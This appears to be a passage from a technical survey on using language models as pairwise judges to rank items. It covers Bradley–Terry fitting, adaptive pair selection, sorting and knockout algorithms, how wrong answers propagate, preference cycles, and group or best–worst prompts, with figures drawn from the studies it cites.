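*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) tested a sparse design using verdicts without probabilities. Six open-weight models judged which of two exam questions examinees would find harder. Examinees' answers showed how hard each question really was. The test used 667 questions from the US medical licensing examination and 528 from an examination for physician assistants.

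Each question was compared with at least 40 others. To choose the pairs, the researchers repeatedly matched a question with whichever eligible one had the fewest comparisons so far, breaking ties at random. The judges compared each pair in both orders, and if a judge's choice changed with the order, each question got half a win. The licensing questions required 13,520 pairs, or 6% of all possible pairs. The researchers then removed comparisons at random and refitted the Bradley–Terry model, doing this 20 times for each number of comparisons.

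The table shows Spearman correlations with real difficulty for four of the judges on the licensing questions. Each comparison takes two calls and involves two questions, so the number of comparisons per question equals the number of calls per question.

| Judge | One direct score | 5 comparisons per question | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.349 | 0.384 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.424 |
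| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 0.263 | 0.349 | 0.377 | 0.389 | 0.396 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.288 | 0.297 | 0.328 | 0.338 | 0.342 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.077 | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.171 | 0.174 |

With ten comparisons per question, or about 1.5% of all pairs, every judge reached at least 95% of the correlation it had with 40 comparisons. But on the physician assistant questions, only three of the six judges did, and the others needed 15. Although the researchers didn't compare every pair, the correlation curves are so flat beyond 20 comparisons per question that doing so would probably have added little.

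Even the best of these judges, Gemma 4, was right on only about 64% of individual pairs of licensing questions, counting self-contradictions as half right. Ten comparisons were still enough to average out most of its random errors. The remaining error came mainly from the difference between Gemma 4's difficulty judgments and the examinees' actual results, which more comparisons can't reduce.

The choice of judge mattered more than the number of comparisons. Gemma 4 did better with five comparisons per question than GPT-OSS did with 40, and better with a single score than Gemma 3 did with 40 comparisons. A stronger judge may make the comparisons unnecessary. On held-out licensing questions, one direct score per question from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 correlated at 0.443 with real difficulty, while Gemma 4's comparisons, combined with simple features such as question length, reached 0.425.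 For the physician assistant questions, the figures were 0.488 and 0.450. The test sets were small, so these differences could be due to chance, but Claude's scores took one call per question instead of about 40.

Studies with human judges reached similar numbers. The medical study cites two of them. A review of 49 sets of comparisons found that 10 to 14 comparisons per item were enough for a reliability of about 0.70, and a reanalysis of 101 datasets recommended about 10 per item. Both measured the stability of the scale, not its agreement with an outside standard.

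### Choosing pairs as the answers come in

Choosing pairs at random wastes some comparisons on pairs whose winner is already obvious. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in one answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the first item's chance of winning. This product is 0.25 for two equal items but only 0.045 for items three points apart. An adaptive method uses the answers so far to look for more informative pairs.

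Comparing evenly matched items instead of random pairs can save more comparisons when the items' latent scores are more spread out. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a random pair provides on average 73% as much information as an evenly matched one, so even perfect matching could save only about a quarter of the comparisons. With a standard deviation of 3, a random pair provides 35% as much, and perfect matching could save about two-thirds.

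In practice the saving is smaller, because matching only similar items links them much like a chain along the ranking. This puts neighbours in the right order more often, but errors in the distances between items build up from one end to the other. A good adaptive method therefore also has to keep distant parts of the ranking connected.

#### The most uncertain gap

The formula of Liusie and colleagues leads to a simple rule for connecting the graph well. The matrix A = (WᵀW)⁻¹ describes the uncertainty in the scores, and the next pair should be the one with the largest value of

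Aᵢᵢ + Aⱼⱼ − 2Aᵢⱼ

This is the variance of the estimated gap between items i and j, in units of σ². Suppose the judge has compared five proposals in a chain: A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with E. The gap between A and E has the highest variance, 4, so the rule picks that pair next. Comparing them closes the chain into a ring and lowers the variance of their gap to 0.8. The most uncertain pairs are now those that aren't neighbours in the ring, each with a variance of 1.2, so the rule picks one of them next.

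The rule doesn't use the judge's answers, so the user can list all the pairs in advance and send all the calls at once. With 48 calls per article, Liusie and colleagues found that choosing pairs by this rule instead of at random raised the correlation of the product of experts by about 0.005 to 0.01. It raised the correlation more, by up to 0.019, when items were scored by counting wins. The advantage disappeared as the number of comparisons grew.

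For the Bradley–Terry version, the rule multiplies the variance by p(1 − p), which favours evenly matched pairs. It did better than the simpler rule when there were few comparisons, but it requires refitting the scores after every answer.

#### Similar items with few comparisons

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used an adaptive method to study what language models prefer. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of events from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty. The list has 124,750 pairs. They fitted a version of Thurstone's model that gives each event its own average and its own scatter, and chose the pairs as follows:

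1. Start with a random design in which every event has the same number of comparisons, and fit the model.
2. Among the pairs not yet compared, find those whose events have similar estimated scores and have taken part in few comparisons. If too few pairs meet both conditions, relax the limits.
3. Ask the model about a random batch of these pairs, adding other random pairs if the batch is too small.
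4. Refit the scores and return to step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

If the random design has d comparisons per event and each of T rounds adds a batch of κ pairs, the method compares Nd/2 + Tκ pairs for N events. For 500 events, with invented settings of 5 comparisons per event and ten rounds of 200 pairs, that is 3,250 pairs, or 2.6% of all possible pairs. Mazeika and colleagues report that the method was more accurate than choosing pairs at random for the same number of questions.

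The random start keeps the graph well connected, and the second condition in step 2 stops a few events from taking up most of the questions. Because the method works in batches, the user waits once per round, not once per answer. It also never asks about the same pair in a later round, which suits a judge that tends to repeat its answers.

As an optional last step, the user can fill in some of the remaining pairs with the fitted model's predictions, where these are confident enough, and refit the scores. Those predictions add no new information from the judge, so they aren't evidence that the judge's preferences are consistent.

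#### Six strategies in simulation

*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of choosing pairs. Its Bayesian version of the Bradley–Terry model gives each latent score a probability distribution instead of a single value, which shows how uncertain each item's rank still is. The six strategies included random choice, random choice without repeats, and entropy, which picks the pair whose winner is most uncertain.

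For each possible next comparison, the other three strategies calculate how either answer would change the ranking and weight the two results by their probability. One picks the pair expected to change the ranking most, another picks the pair expected to most reduce uncertainty about the ranks, and the last picks the pair expected to give the greatest separation between the items' scores relative to their uncertainty.

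The researchers simulated 5 to 25 items with known scores and ran each combination of settings 50 times. The entropy strategy recovered the ranking best at low and moderate noise, but its lead shrank as noise increased, and the separation strategy overtook it at the highest level. The researchers suggest that when answers are very noisy, the entropy strategy keeps choosing comparisons whose uncertainty another answer won't resolve. At moderate noise, the strategy that looked ahead to reduce uncertainty about the ranks came last of the six, behind random choice.

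Only four of the 20 combinations of set size and budget in these simulations had fewer comparisons than pairs. The budget was 5 to 30 times the number of items, so ten items with the second-smallest budget received 100 comparisons, more than twice the number of pairs. The study therefore mainly shows which comparisons are worth repeating and gives less evidence about which pairs to skip.

Repeating a question is also more useful in the simulation than with a language model, because the simulated judge's errors were independent each time and a language model's often aren't. With 15 items and 450 comparisons, selecting pairs by entropy covered only 49% of the 105 pairs, so many of the comparisons were repeats. A language model might have given the same answers again.

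#### When adaptive choice is worth the trouble

Choosing pairs adaptively helps most when each item can take part in only a few comparisons and the items differ widely in quality. Many random pairs would then have a predictable winner, and the first few results are enough to identify those pairs. Adaptive choice helps little when the items are close in quality, because almost every pair is then about equally informative. It also helps less once each item has had enough comparisons for the random errors to be small.

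For the summaries, using the judge's probabilities improved the results far more than choosing better pairs did, so it makes sense to use them first when they are available. For a one-off ranking, a balanced random design with 10 to 20 comparisons per item is also easier to run than an adaptive method, because the user can send all the calls at once. An adaptive method makes more sense if the calls are expensive or the user cares about only part of the ranking.

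Choosing pairs adaptively also makes the precision harder to assess. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite the assessment researcher Tom Bramley's warning that adaptive pairing can inflate the usual measure of reliability, so a ranking looks more trustworthy than it is. One safeguard is to leave some randomly chosen pairs out of the fit and check how often the fitted scores predict the judge's answers on them. This tests only whether the scores reproduce the judge's preferences, so checking the judge's accuracy still requires items of known quality.

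## What do sorting and knockout methods save, and what do wrong answers do to them?

Sorting methods also choose each comparison based on earlier answers, but they treat every answer as final. They rely on transitivity to skip most pairs, as the binary insertion example showed, so one wrong answer can also reverse the order of pairs the judge never compared.

### Sorting eight proposals

Suppose a model judges eight proposals, A to H, whose true order is alphabetical. They arrive in the order F, C, A, H, D, G, B, E. Merge sort combines short sorted lists into longer ones:

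1. The judge compares F with C, A with H, D with G, and B with E. These four comparisons give the sorted lists CF, AH, DG and BE.
2. To merge CF with AH, the judge compares only the top items of the two lists. A beats C and goes first, then C beats H, and F beats H. Three comparisons give ACFH, and three more merge the other two lists into BDEG.
3. Merging ACFH with BDEG in the same way takes seven comparisons and gives the full order.

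The method uses 17 comparisons, against 28 for all pairs and a theoretical minimum of 16. A is compared only with H, C and B. The method ranks A above D because A beat B and B beat D.

Other methods skip pairs differently. Quicksort, which LOTUS uses, splits the items around a reference item called the pivot. Heapsort arranges the items in a tree where each item ranks above the two below it, so the best item is at the top. After removing that item, heapsort needs about two comparisons per level to find the next best. A sliding pass starts at the bottom of an existing list, compares neighbours, and swaps them if the lower one wins, so the best item rises to the top. Each further pass brings up the next best.

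| Method | What it finds | Comparisons, 100 items | Comparisons, 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | The winner | 99 | 999 |
| Ten sliding passes | The top ten, in order | 945 | 9,945 |
| Merge sort | The full order | at most 573 | at most 8,977 |
| Quicksort | The full order | 648 on average | 10,986 on average |
| Heapsort | The full order | at most about 1,140 | at most about 17,900 |
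| All pairs | The full order, and any cycles | 4,950 | 499,500 |

Asking about each pair in both orders doubles these numbers. Heapsort's count in the table is high, but it produces the best items first and can stop early, so finding the top ten of 100 takes at most about 300 comparisons. A knockout doesn't identify the second-best item, which could be any of those that lost to the winner. With 100 items, at most seven did, so finding the second-best takes up to six more comparisons.

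### Pairwise Ranking Prompting

*Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (Qin, Jagerman and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of these methods with language models. For each of 97 search queries, the judge was asked to take 100 passages found by a keyword search and put the most relevant ones first. It saw each pair in both orders, and the pair counted as a tie if its two answers disagreed. The researchers tested three methods, which were comparing all pairs, heapsort and ten sliding passes.

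The table shows the results on two sets of queries, from 2019 and 2020. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when relevant passages appear in the top ten, especially near the top. The keyword search alone scored 50.6 on the 2019 set and 48.0 on the 2020 set.

| Judge | All pairs | Heapsort | Ten sliding passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL (3 billion parameters) | 69.8 / 68.1 | 69.3 / 65.9 | 68.7 / 66.6 |
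| FLAN-T5-XXL (11 billion) | 69.9 / 69.9 | 67.8 / 67.8 | 67.0 / 67.4 |
| FLAN-UL2 (20 billion) | 72.4 / 70.7 | 71.9 / 69.4 | 72.7 / 70.5 |

Comparing all pairs takes 9,900 calls per query, while ten sliding passes take about 1,900. The methods that make fewer calls lost at most 3 points, and with the largest judge the sliding passes lost almost nothing.

The test suited them partly because its measure doesn't count mistakes below the top ten, where ten sliding passes leave most of the list unsorted. The passes also started from the keyword search's order, which was already much better than random, whereas unread proposals come with no such order.

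### PAIRS

*Aligning with Human Judgement* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adapts merge sort to allow for doubtful answers. Its method, PAIRS, uses the probability the judge gives each option. When one option is clearly more probable, PAIRS proceeds like an ordinary merge sort. When the two probabilities are close, it keeps both possible orders as candidates. It scores each candidate by multiplying the judge's probabilities for its neighbouring pairs, and drops the lowest-scoring candidates when there are too many.

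In a test on sets of 16 news summaries, PAIRS needed about 30% as many comparisons as Elo ratings to agree equally well with human judgments. Elo is a rating system from chess that adjusts both players' ratings after each game. The 30% figure is for the version of PAIRS that keeps a single candidate, which is plain merge sort, so the saving came from sorting and not from how PAIRS handles uncertainty.

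Elo is also a fairly weak baseline, because it was designed for players whose strength changes over time. Merge sort needs at most 49 comparisons to rank 16 summaries. With 48 calls on randomly chosen pairs, the product of experts came within 0.017 of its result for all pairs. Sorting therefore has no clear advantage over a good statistical model here.

Keeping several candidates helped GPT-3.5, the weaker judge, more than GPT-4. Over ten runs with different starting orders, it raised the average correlation between GPT-3.5's rankings and human coherence ratings from 0.36 to 0.42, while GPT-4's stayed at 0.53. Liu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's more transitive answers, which leave less for the extra candidates to correct. Both models are now out of date, but if that explanation is right, plain merge sort may be enough for a consistent judge.

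For large sets, PAIRS can sort a sample of items and then place each remaining item in that order by binary search. With a sample of 100, sorting takes at most 573 comparisons and each remaining item takes at most seven. A set of 1,000 would need at most 6,873 comparisons, instead of up to 8,977 to sort the whole set. Items that land between the same two sampled items stay tied.

### Knockout Assessment

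A knockout can also produce a score for every item. In *Knockout LLM Assessment* (Sandan, Dinh and Niehues, 2025), the judge sees two answers to the same question and scores each one. The higher-scoring answer advances, and each answer's final score is the average of its scores across rounds. With N answers this takes N − 1 calls, or twice that if the judge sees each pair in both orders, which is about as many as scoring each answer separately once or twice.

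Sandan and colleagues tested three Llama models on university exam answers and machine translations. They report that the knockout in both orders raised the correlation with expert scores by 0.07 on average, although the nine results they list give an average rise of 0.06. With the knockout, the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, did better on exams but worse on translations, where its correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.27. They suggest that the model could already score translations well one at a time and that seeing a second translation added noise.

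They also found that exam scores were more accurate for answers that survived the first round, and took this as evidence that more comparisons help. But the survivors are also the stronger answers, which may be easier to score. For translations, the survivors' scores were less accurate.

### Finding a maximum and sorting with small models

*Verbalized Algorithms* (Lall, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) compared knockouts and sorting with simpler prompts, using Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The models often failed to find the largest of 1,000 numbers when asked in a single prompt. A knockout almost always found the number and was several orders of magnitude faster than working through the list one comparison at a time. Letting the models reason before each answer made the knockout almost ten times slower and did little to improve its accuracy.

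They then sorted lists of 100 texts or cities by quicksort, asking about each pair in both orders. By comparing items, a 4-billion-parameter model ranked product reviews, business reviews and city populations better than a 32-billion-parameter model that scored them. The two were about equal on the sentiment of film reviews. Reasoning greatly improved accuracy in sorting, unlike in the knockout, but it also took much longer.

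### Why the cheapest method depends on how calls run

*Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?* (Wisznia, Bolaños and colleagues, 2025) counts runs of the model instead of individual comparisons. A graphics processor can handle several prompts in one run, which is called batching. Quicksort suits batching well because its comparisons with a given pivot don't depend on each other. Heapsort needs the result of each comparison to determine the next one.

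Caching means storing an answer and reusing it when the same question comes up. It helps bubble sort, which makes repeated sliding passes and often compares the same neighbours more than once. The table shows the average numbers for finding the top ten of 100 search results on one dataset, with FLAN-T5-large as the judge.

| Method | Comparisons | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Heapsort | 225 | 225 |
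| Quicksort, batches of 2 | 245 | 127 |
| Quicksort, batches of up to 128 | 245 | 13 |
| Bubble sort, no cache | 778 | 778 |
| Bubble sort, with cache | 778 | 360 |

Without batching, heapsort needs the fewest runs. With batches of only two, quicksort needs about 45% fewer runs on average across the study. Caching removes 46% of bubble sort's runs on average.

Fewer runs don't always take less time, because a run with two prompts can take longer than a run with one. Over six datasets, quicksort with batches of two used just over half as many runs as heapsort but took about 10% longer in total. With batches of up to 128, quicksort took less than a fifth of heapsort's time.

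Batching also doesn't save money for customers who pay by the token, since 128 comparisons contain the same text whether they run together or separately. For these customers, heapsort remains a good choice for finding the top few items and merge sort for a full order. Quicksort is better for someone who runs the model on their own hardware or wants a quick result. Caching saves money in either case, and it loses little if the judge would have repeated its answer.

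Neither technique changes which answers the method uses, so the ranking stays the same, but the choice of sorting method can affect the ranking's quality. On a collection of arguments about controversial questions, the starting ranking from keyword search scored 0.442 out of 1. Heapsort lowered the score to 0.332 and one version of quicksort lowered it to 0.268, while bubble sort left it almost unchanged at 0.447. Wisznia and colleagues suggest that bubble sort is more stable when answers aren't transitive because it compares neighbours. It may also have avoided a drop because it keeps more of the starting order.

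### How one wrong answer spreads

In the earlier merge sort of eight proposals, a single mistake in the first round can put the best proposal, A, last. If the judge chooses H over A, A is placed behind H in their short list and can't be compared with any other proposal until H has been placed. H is the worst of the eight, so it goes to the bottom and A ends up below it. The final order is B, C, D, E, F, G, H, A, with seven pairs reversed. If the judge's only mistake were instead to choose B over A in the last merge, only those two would change places.

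A sliding pass over the finished list might not correct A's position. It would compare A with H first, and if the judge repeated its mistake, A would stay where it was. If the judge had compared every pair, A would have had six wins to offset this loss.

In quicksort, the damage from a wrong answer depends on the pivots. In the earlier example of five proposals, the one wrong answer was that E beat A. If the first pivot is A or E, which happens two times in five, quicksort compares them and puts them in the wrong order. Either way, four pairs are reversed. With A as the pivot, for example, the result is E, A, B, C, D. Any other first pivot separates A and E, so they are never compared and the mistake does no harm. The average damage is 2/5 × 4 = 1.6 reversed pairs, compared with one if the user reads every answer directly.

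Gui and Shen (2026), in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, worked this out for lists of any length. Two items that are d places apart in the true ranking meet with probability 2/(d + 1), because one of them has to be the first pivot chosen from that stretch of the ranking. A wrong answer then reverses d pairs. The expected damage is therefore

2d / (d + 1)

This is 1 for neighbours, 1.8 for items nine places apart, and never more than 2. Quicksort rarely compares items that are far apart, but a mistake about them does more damage, and the two effects almost balance.

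If every answer is wrong with probability p, adding up the damage over all pairs gives the expected number of reversed pairs:

p × [n² + 3n − 2(n + 1)Hₙ] + terms of order p²

In this formula, n is the number of items and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For 100 items, Hₙ is about 5.19 and the bracket is about 9,252. With an error rate of 5%, quicksort would reverse about 463 of the 4,950 pairs, or 9.3%. About 32 of its roughly 648 comparisons would be wrong, so each wrong answer would reverse about 14 pairs on average.

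Asking about every pair would give about 248 wrong answers, and quicksort gets nearly twice as many pairs wrong. The answers for every pair may contain cycles and don't yet form a ranking. Ranking the items by their number of wins corrects many of the mistakes, leaving about 110 pairs in the wrong order by a rough calculation that treats the win counts as normally distributed. Compared with this ranking, quicksort makes 13% of the comparisons and reverses about four times as many pairs.

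The figure of 463 is an approximation that becomes exact only as p approaches zero. It omits the terms for two or more mistakes, and Gui and Shen's guaranteed limit on those terms grows so quickly with n that it is useless for 100 items. They also cite a 2004 result by Alonso and colleagues for long lists with low error rates, which gives roughly n²p, or 500 in this example. This suggests that 463 is about right.

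#### Mistakes about close items do less damage

Like Gu and Xu's formula, this one assumes the same error rate for every pair, although real judges make most of their mistakes on close pairs. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a judging model called JEV compared 27,367 pairs of statements in both orders. JEV could also declare a tie, so the probability it gave its choice could be below 50%. Swapping the order changed the winner in 37% of those pairs, which accounted for about 84% of all the changes. None of the 12,103 winners changed where the probability was above 95%.

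These figures aren't error rates, because a changed winner shows inconsistency, and a judge can be consistently wrong. But if mistakes are also concentrated on close items, most of them reverse only one or two pairs, and quicksort adds few errors to those the judge would make anyway.

#### Designs that limit the damage

A wrong answer causes the most errors when the method infers many skipped pairs from it. Gui and Shen show this for a related task, in which a judge decides whether two records describe the same thing. If A matches B and B matches C, the method assumes that A matches C. When 100 records all describe one publication and the method compares one of them with all the others, a wrong "different" separates a single record from the rest and makes 99 pairs wrong. If the method compares the records in a chain, each with the next, a wrong "different" in the middle splits them into two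 groups of 50 and makes 2,500 pairs wrong.

In simulations with 100 records and a 10% error rate, comparing everything with one record first wrongly separated 17% of the pairs, while asking about pairs in random order wrongly separated 46%. Asking about the most similar records first did best with real answers from a small Qwen model about citations, although in theory it should do worse than random order because it tends to create long chains of inference. The model was wrong on 2.2% of the questions this order required, compared with 8.4% when everything was compared with one record first. Redistributing the errors at random removed the advantage. A good design therefore needs both short chains of inference and questions that the judge answers reliably.

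In a ranking, quicksort keeps the chains of inference short because the order of each pair it skips follows from two comparisons with the same pivot. The first pivot matters most, since the placement of every other item depends on it. Comparing it with the other items in both orders takes only 99 extra calls for 100 items. PAIRS instead limits the effect of wrong answers by not treating the judge's low-confidence answers as final.

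In a knockout, a single wrong answer can eliminate the best item, even in the first round. If the judge picks the best item over any rival 95% of the time, the best of 100 items wins all seven of its matches only 70% of the time. Repeating each match in the last three rounds twice more and taking the majority would raise this to about 80%. Those rounds contain only six matches, so this would take 12 extra comparisons. The improvement assumes that repeated answers are independent, so changing the wording or the judge is better than repeating an identical prompt.

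### When the answers form cycles

Sorting methods return a single order even when no order fits all of the judge's answers. Among the five proposals, A beats B, B beats E, and E beats A. In a knockout between these three, the winner is whichever proposal sits out the first match. If A and B play first, A wins and then loses to E. If B and E play first, B wins and then loses to A. If A and E play first, E wins and then loses to B.

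The frequency of cycles varies widely. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, the rates for long answers to questions were between 4.7% and 15.3%. When JEV compared all pairs of 80 responses, only 639 of the 82,160 possible triples (0.8%) were cycles. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) cites evidence that cycles are more common with smaller models and with complex or subjective tasks. Pokharel and colleagues cite a study that found cycles more often among items of similar quality, where ordering them wrongly also matters least.

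Cycles are an extreme form of inconsistency. A stricter test, strong stochastic transitivity, also takes the size of the preferences into account. If a judge prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, it should prefer A to C at least 80% of the time. If it prefers A to C only 60% of the time, it fails the test without creating a cycle. JEV's answers passed the basic test, that A beats C more often than not, in 98% of triples, but passed the strict test in only 80%. Such a judge is good enough for sorting, but the distances between its latent scores are less reliable.

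#### Several orders in one judge

Some inconsistency follows a pattern. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of rankings often predicted hidden answers better than a single scale did. They also estimated how many rankings each judge's answers contained. Their measure is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 2 if two rankings share it equally. The table shows four of their seven judges.

| Judge | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives of isotopes | Jokes | City populations |
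|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |

The fits marked with an asterisk were unreliable. The model allowed at most five rankings. In tests on simulated data, it recovered up to four well but not five, so the 4.9 is also doubtful. The researchers point out that errors correlated between comparisons could produce similar patterns. Nobody has yet checked the separate rankings against other evidence, such as the models' reasoning.

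Cities have only one correct ranking by population, so if a judge produces several, they reflect its errors. DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver 41st out of 50 cities in its main ranking but third in two others, which together had 41% of the weight. Of the triples that included Denver, 13.8% failed the strict test of transitivity, compared with 5.7% of all triples. A single ranking would give Denver one position and hide this inconsistency. Looking up the population or using a better judge would fix the problem.

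For moral dilemmas, the rankings can represent different values. People's answers about whom a self-driving car should spare also contained more than one ranking. The main one, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, protected doctors and executives at their expense. Gemma 4's single ranking resembled the first. Forcing such answers into one order, like taking a vote, may be a reasonable way to reach a decision, but the result doesn't represent everyone's values and can change if the weights change.

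#### Choosing an order anyway

A user who needs one order can look for the one that contradicts the fewest of the judge's answers. For the five proposals, that is A, B, C, D, E, which contradicts only E's win over A. Finding this order is computationally hard for large sets and requires an answer for every pair. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tests five ranking methods on judges whose answers form cycles, including this one and a fast approximation based on counting wins.

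Quicksort gives a weaker guarantee with far fewer comparisons. Lall and colleagues cite a proof that, even when the judge's answers contain cycles, quicksort's order contradicts on average at most three times as many answers as the best possible order. With the five proposals, it contradicts three answers if the first pivot is A or E and one otherwise. The average is 1.8, and the best possible order contradicts one. The guarantee covers agreement with the judge's answers, including those it would have given about skipped pairs, but not whether those answers are correct.

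The result of a sort depends on the order of the comparisons, so a user can detect cycles and other inconsistencies by shuffling the items and sorting them again. Two merge sorts of 100 proposals take at most 1,146 comparisons, less than a quarter of the number needed to compare every pair. If a proposal is near the top in one run and in the middle in the other, the judge isn't ranking it consistently, and its position in either list shouldn't decide whether it gets funded.

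## Can group prompts, or a mix of scores and comparisons, replace most pairs?

Sampling and sorting reduce the number of pairs, but the judge still sees two items at a time. A user can also put more items into one prompt, compare every item with the same reference item, score every item and compare only those with the highest scores, or train a smaller model on a limited set of comparisons. The table shows how much judging typical versions of these methods require when the judge sees each pair or group once.

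| Method | Calls for N items | Calls for 1,000 items | Item texts the judge reads, 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank groups of ten, three rounds | 3N/10 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Best–worst choices among four items | 2N | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Compare each item with one reference item | N − 1 | 999 | 1,998 |
| Score all, then compare every pair of the top 50 | N + 1,225 | 2,225 | 3,450 |
| Train a scorer on 2,000 comparisons | 2,000, plus N runs of the scorer | 2,000 | 4,000 |
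| All pairs | N(N − 1)/2 | 499,500 | 999,000 |

### Ranking several items in one prompt

If a judge ranks ten proposals, its answer implies the results of 45 pairwise comparisons. In general, a ranking of m items implies m(m − 1)/2 results. The user splits the items into groups, has the judge rank each group, then regroups the items and repeats. The Bradley–Terry model can turn the implied results into a latent score for each item.

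*Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (Haak and Schaer, 2025) compared group ranking with pairwise comparison in simulations of 1,000 texts with known scores from 1 to 1,000. The simulated judge was right 80% of the time when two texts were 90 points apart, and more often when the gap was wider. In some runs it also consistently misjudged up to 200 of the texts. Ranking groups of ten in three rounds gave a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the true order. Pairwise comparison gave 0.92 after 24 rounds, with each text compared once per round.

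A group of ten contains five times as much text as a pair, so Haak and Schaer counted each group as five calls. By that count, the 300 groups equal 1,500 calls, compared with 12,000 for the pairwise comparisons. With the prices and text lengths from the earlier Claude Fable 5.2 example, the groups would cost $14.40, the pairs $192, and scoring every item once $12.

The saving comes from getting more pairs out of each prompt. The 300 rankings imply 13,500 pairs, slightly more than the 12,000 direct comparisons, but for the same number of pairs, the implied ones gave worse results. A ranking of ten items carries at most 22 bits of information, while 45 separate comparisons can carry up to 45 bits. The pairs implied by a ranking also can't contain a cycle, so they can't show whether the judge is inconsistent within a group. The Bradley–Terry model treats the implied pairs as independent answers,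 so it makes the latent scores look more certain than they are.

Haak and Schaer also tested the method on real data, because a simulation can't show how well a language model keeps track of ten texts at once. In 3,673 news sentences that experts had labelled as biased or not, OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano classified 79.6% correctly with 24 rounds of pairs and 78.4% with three rounds of groups. The larger GPT-5-mini classified 80.3% correctly with groups and 78.0% when it judged each sentence on its own. Comparisons don't provide a cutoff between biased and unbiased sentences, so Haak and Schaer counted every sentence with an above-average score as biased, which works only if about half of the sentences are biased.

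On Reddit posts about minorities and other groups, which people had labelled from supportive to discriminatory, GPT-5-mini's direct scores correlated slightly better with the labels (0.542) than its group rankings did (0.537). Among the critical and discriminatory posts, the group rankings did better, at 0.536 against 0.505. Haak and Schaer doubt the quality of these labels, which average four loosely ordered categories. GPT-5-nano's group rankings reached only 0.346 on the full set, but nobody tested its direct scores there, so the group format may not be the cause.

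Zhao and colleagues also use group ranking inside a merge sort, where the model first sorts small groups of m items. To merge two sorted lists, the model ranks the next m/2 items of each list together. The method moves items to the merged list in that order until one list's share runs out, then refills the group. For N items, the number of calls grows with (N/m)(1 + log(N/m)). In a test on search results with GPT-5 mini, this merge sort scored 0.73 out of 1, the same as the group version of bubble sort, at a sixth of the cost. Quicksort with pairwise comparisons scored 0.72.

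The task still matters more than the sorting method. When Zhao and colleagues had models order 200 basketball players by height, direct scoring beat every kind of comparison because the models could recall the heights. Putting m players into each scoring prompt cut the calls needed for N players to N/m but made the scores slightly less accurate.

#### Best–worst choices

In a best–worst choice, the judge sees four items and names the one with the most of some quality and the one with the least. If it picks A as best and D as worst, then A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. One answer therefore settles five of the six pairs, all except B against C. An item's score is the share of its appearances in which the judge picked it as best, minus the share in which the judge picked it as worst.

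*What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) estimates that reliable scores for N items require about 2N sets of four, with each item appearing in eight sets. In *You are an expert annotator* (2024), Bagdon, Karmalkar and colleagues formed the sets so that no two texts appeared together more than once, which keeps the judge from repeating comparisons it has already made.

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) found that, with human judges, 3N best–worst answers for N items were as reliable as ten ratings per item. That is 70% fewer answers, but each answer picks the best and worst of four items, so people saw each item 12 times instead of ten. A user who pays for a model by the token would save on output but not on input.

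Language models may need far more sets than people do. In *CHEER-Ekman* (2025), which used best–worst choices to classify sentences by emotion, results improved markedly up to 24N sets and were best at 36N. For 1,000 items, 36N is 36,000 calls, or 7% of the number of pairs, but the judge reads as much text as in 72,000 pairwise comparisons. With fewer than 73 items, 36N sets take more calls than comparing every pair. This result comes from a single classification task, where a small error in a score can change the label, so a user who needs only a ranking may need fewer sets.

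### Comparing everything with one reference item

Comparing each item with the same reference, as in the star design described earlier, takes N − 1 calls if the reference comes from the set, and each new item adds one call. But a single plain answer shows only whether an item is above or below the reference. If C is the reference among the five proposals, the answers place A and B above it and D and E below it, but don't rank A against B or D against E. Finer distinctions require graded answers, the judge's probabilities or many questions per item.

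Benchmarks that rank language models often give every model the same large set of prompts, and a judge compares each model's answers with those of a reference model. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested this method with 22 models and 750 prompts. They used each model in turn as the reference and compared the resulting ranking with one based on all 231 pairs of models. The table shows the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

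| Reference model | Strength | Agreement with the all-pairs ranking (Kendall's tau) | Pairs of models in a different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Middling | 0.957 | 5 |
| Average over all 22 | – | 0.901 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Weak | 0.827 | 20 |
| o3 | Strongest | 0.818 | 21 |

OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, made the worst reference because it won too often to separate the others. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. On average, two models received different verdicts against o3 on 45% of the prompts. Even with o3 Mini, the most informative reference, the verdicts differed on only 61%.

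Under the Bradley–Terry model, the farther a reference is from two items, the more answers it takes to tell them apart. Suppose the items are one point apart, and the user wants the measured difference to be twice its standard error. Comparing them directly takes about 15 independent answers. Comparing each to a reference halfway between them takes about 31 answers per item. If the reference is three points below the weaker item, it takes about 290 per item, because the two items beat the reference at similar rates, 95% and 98%.

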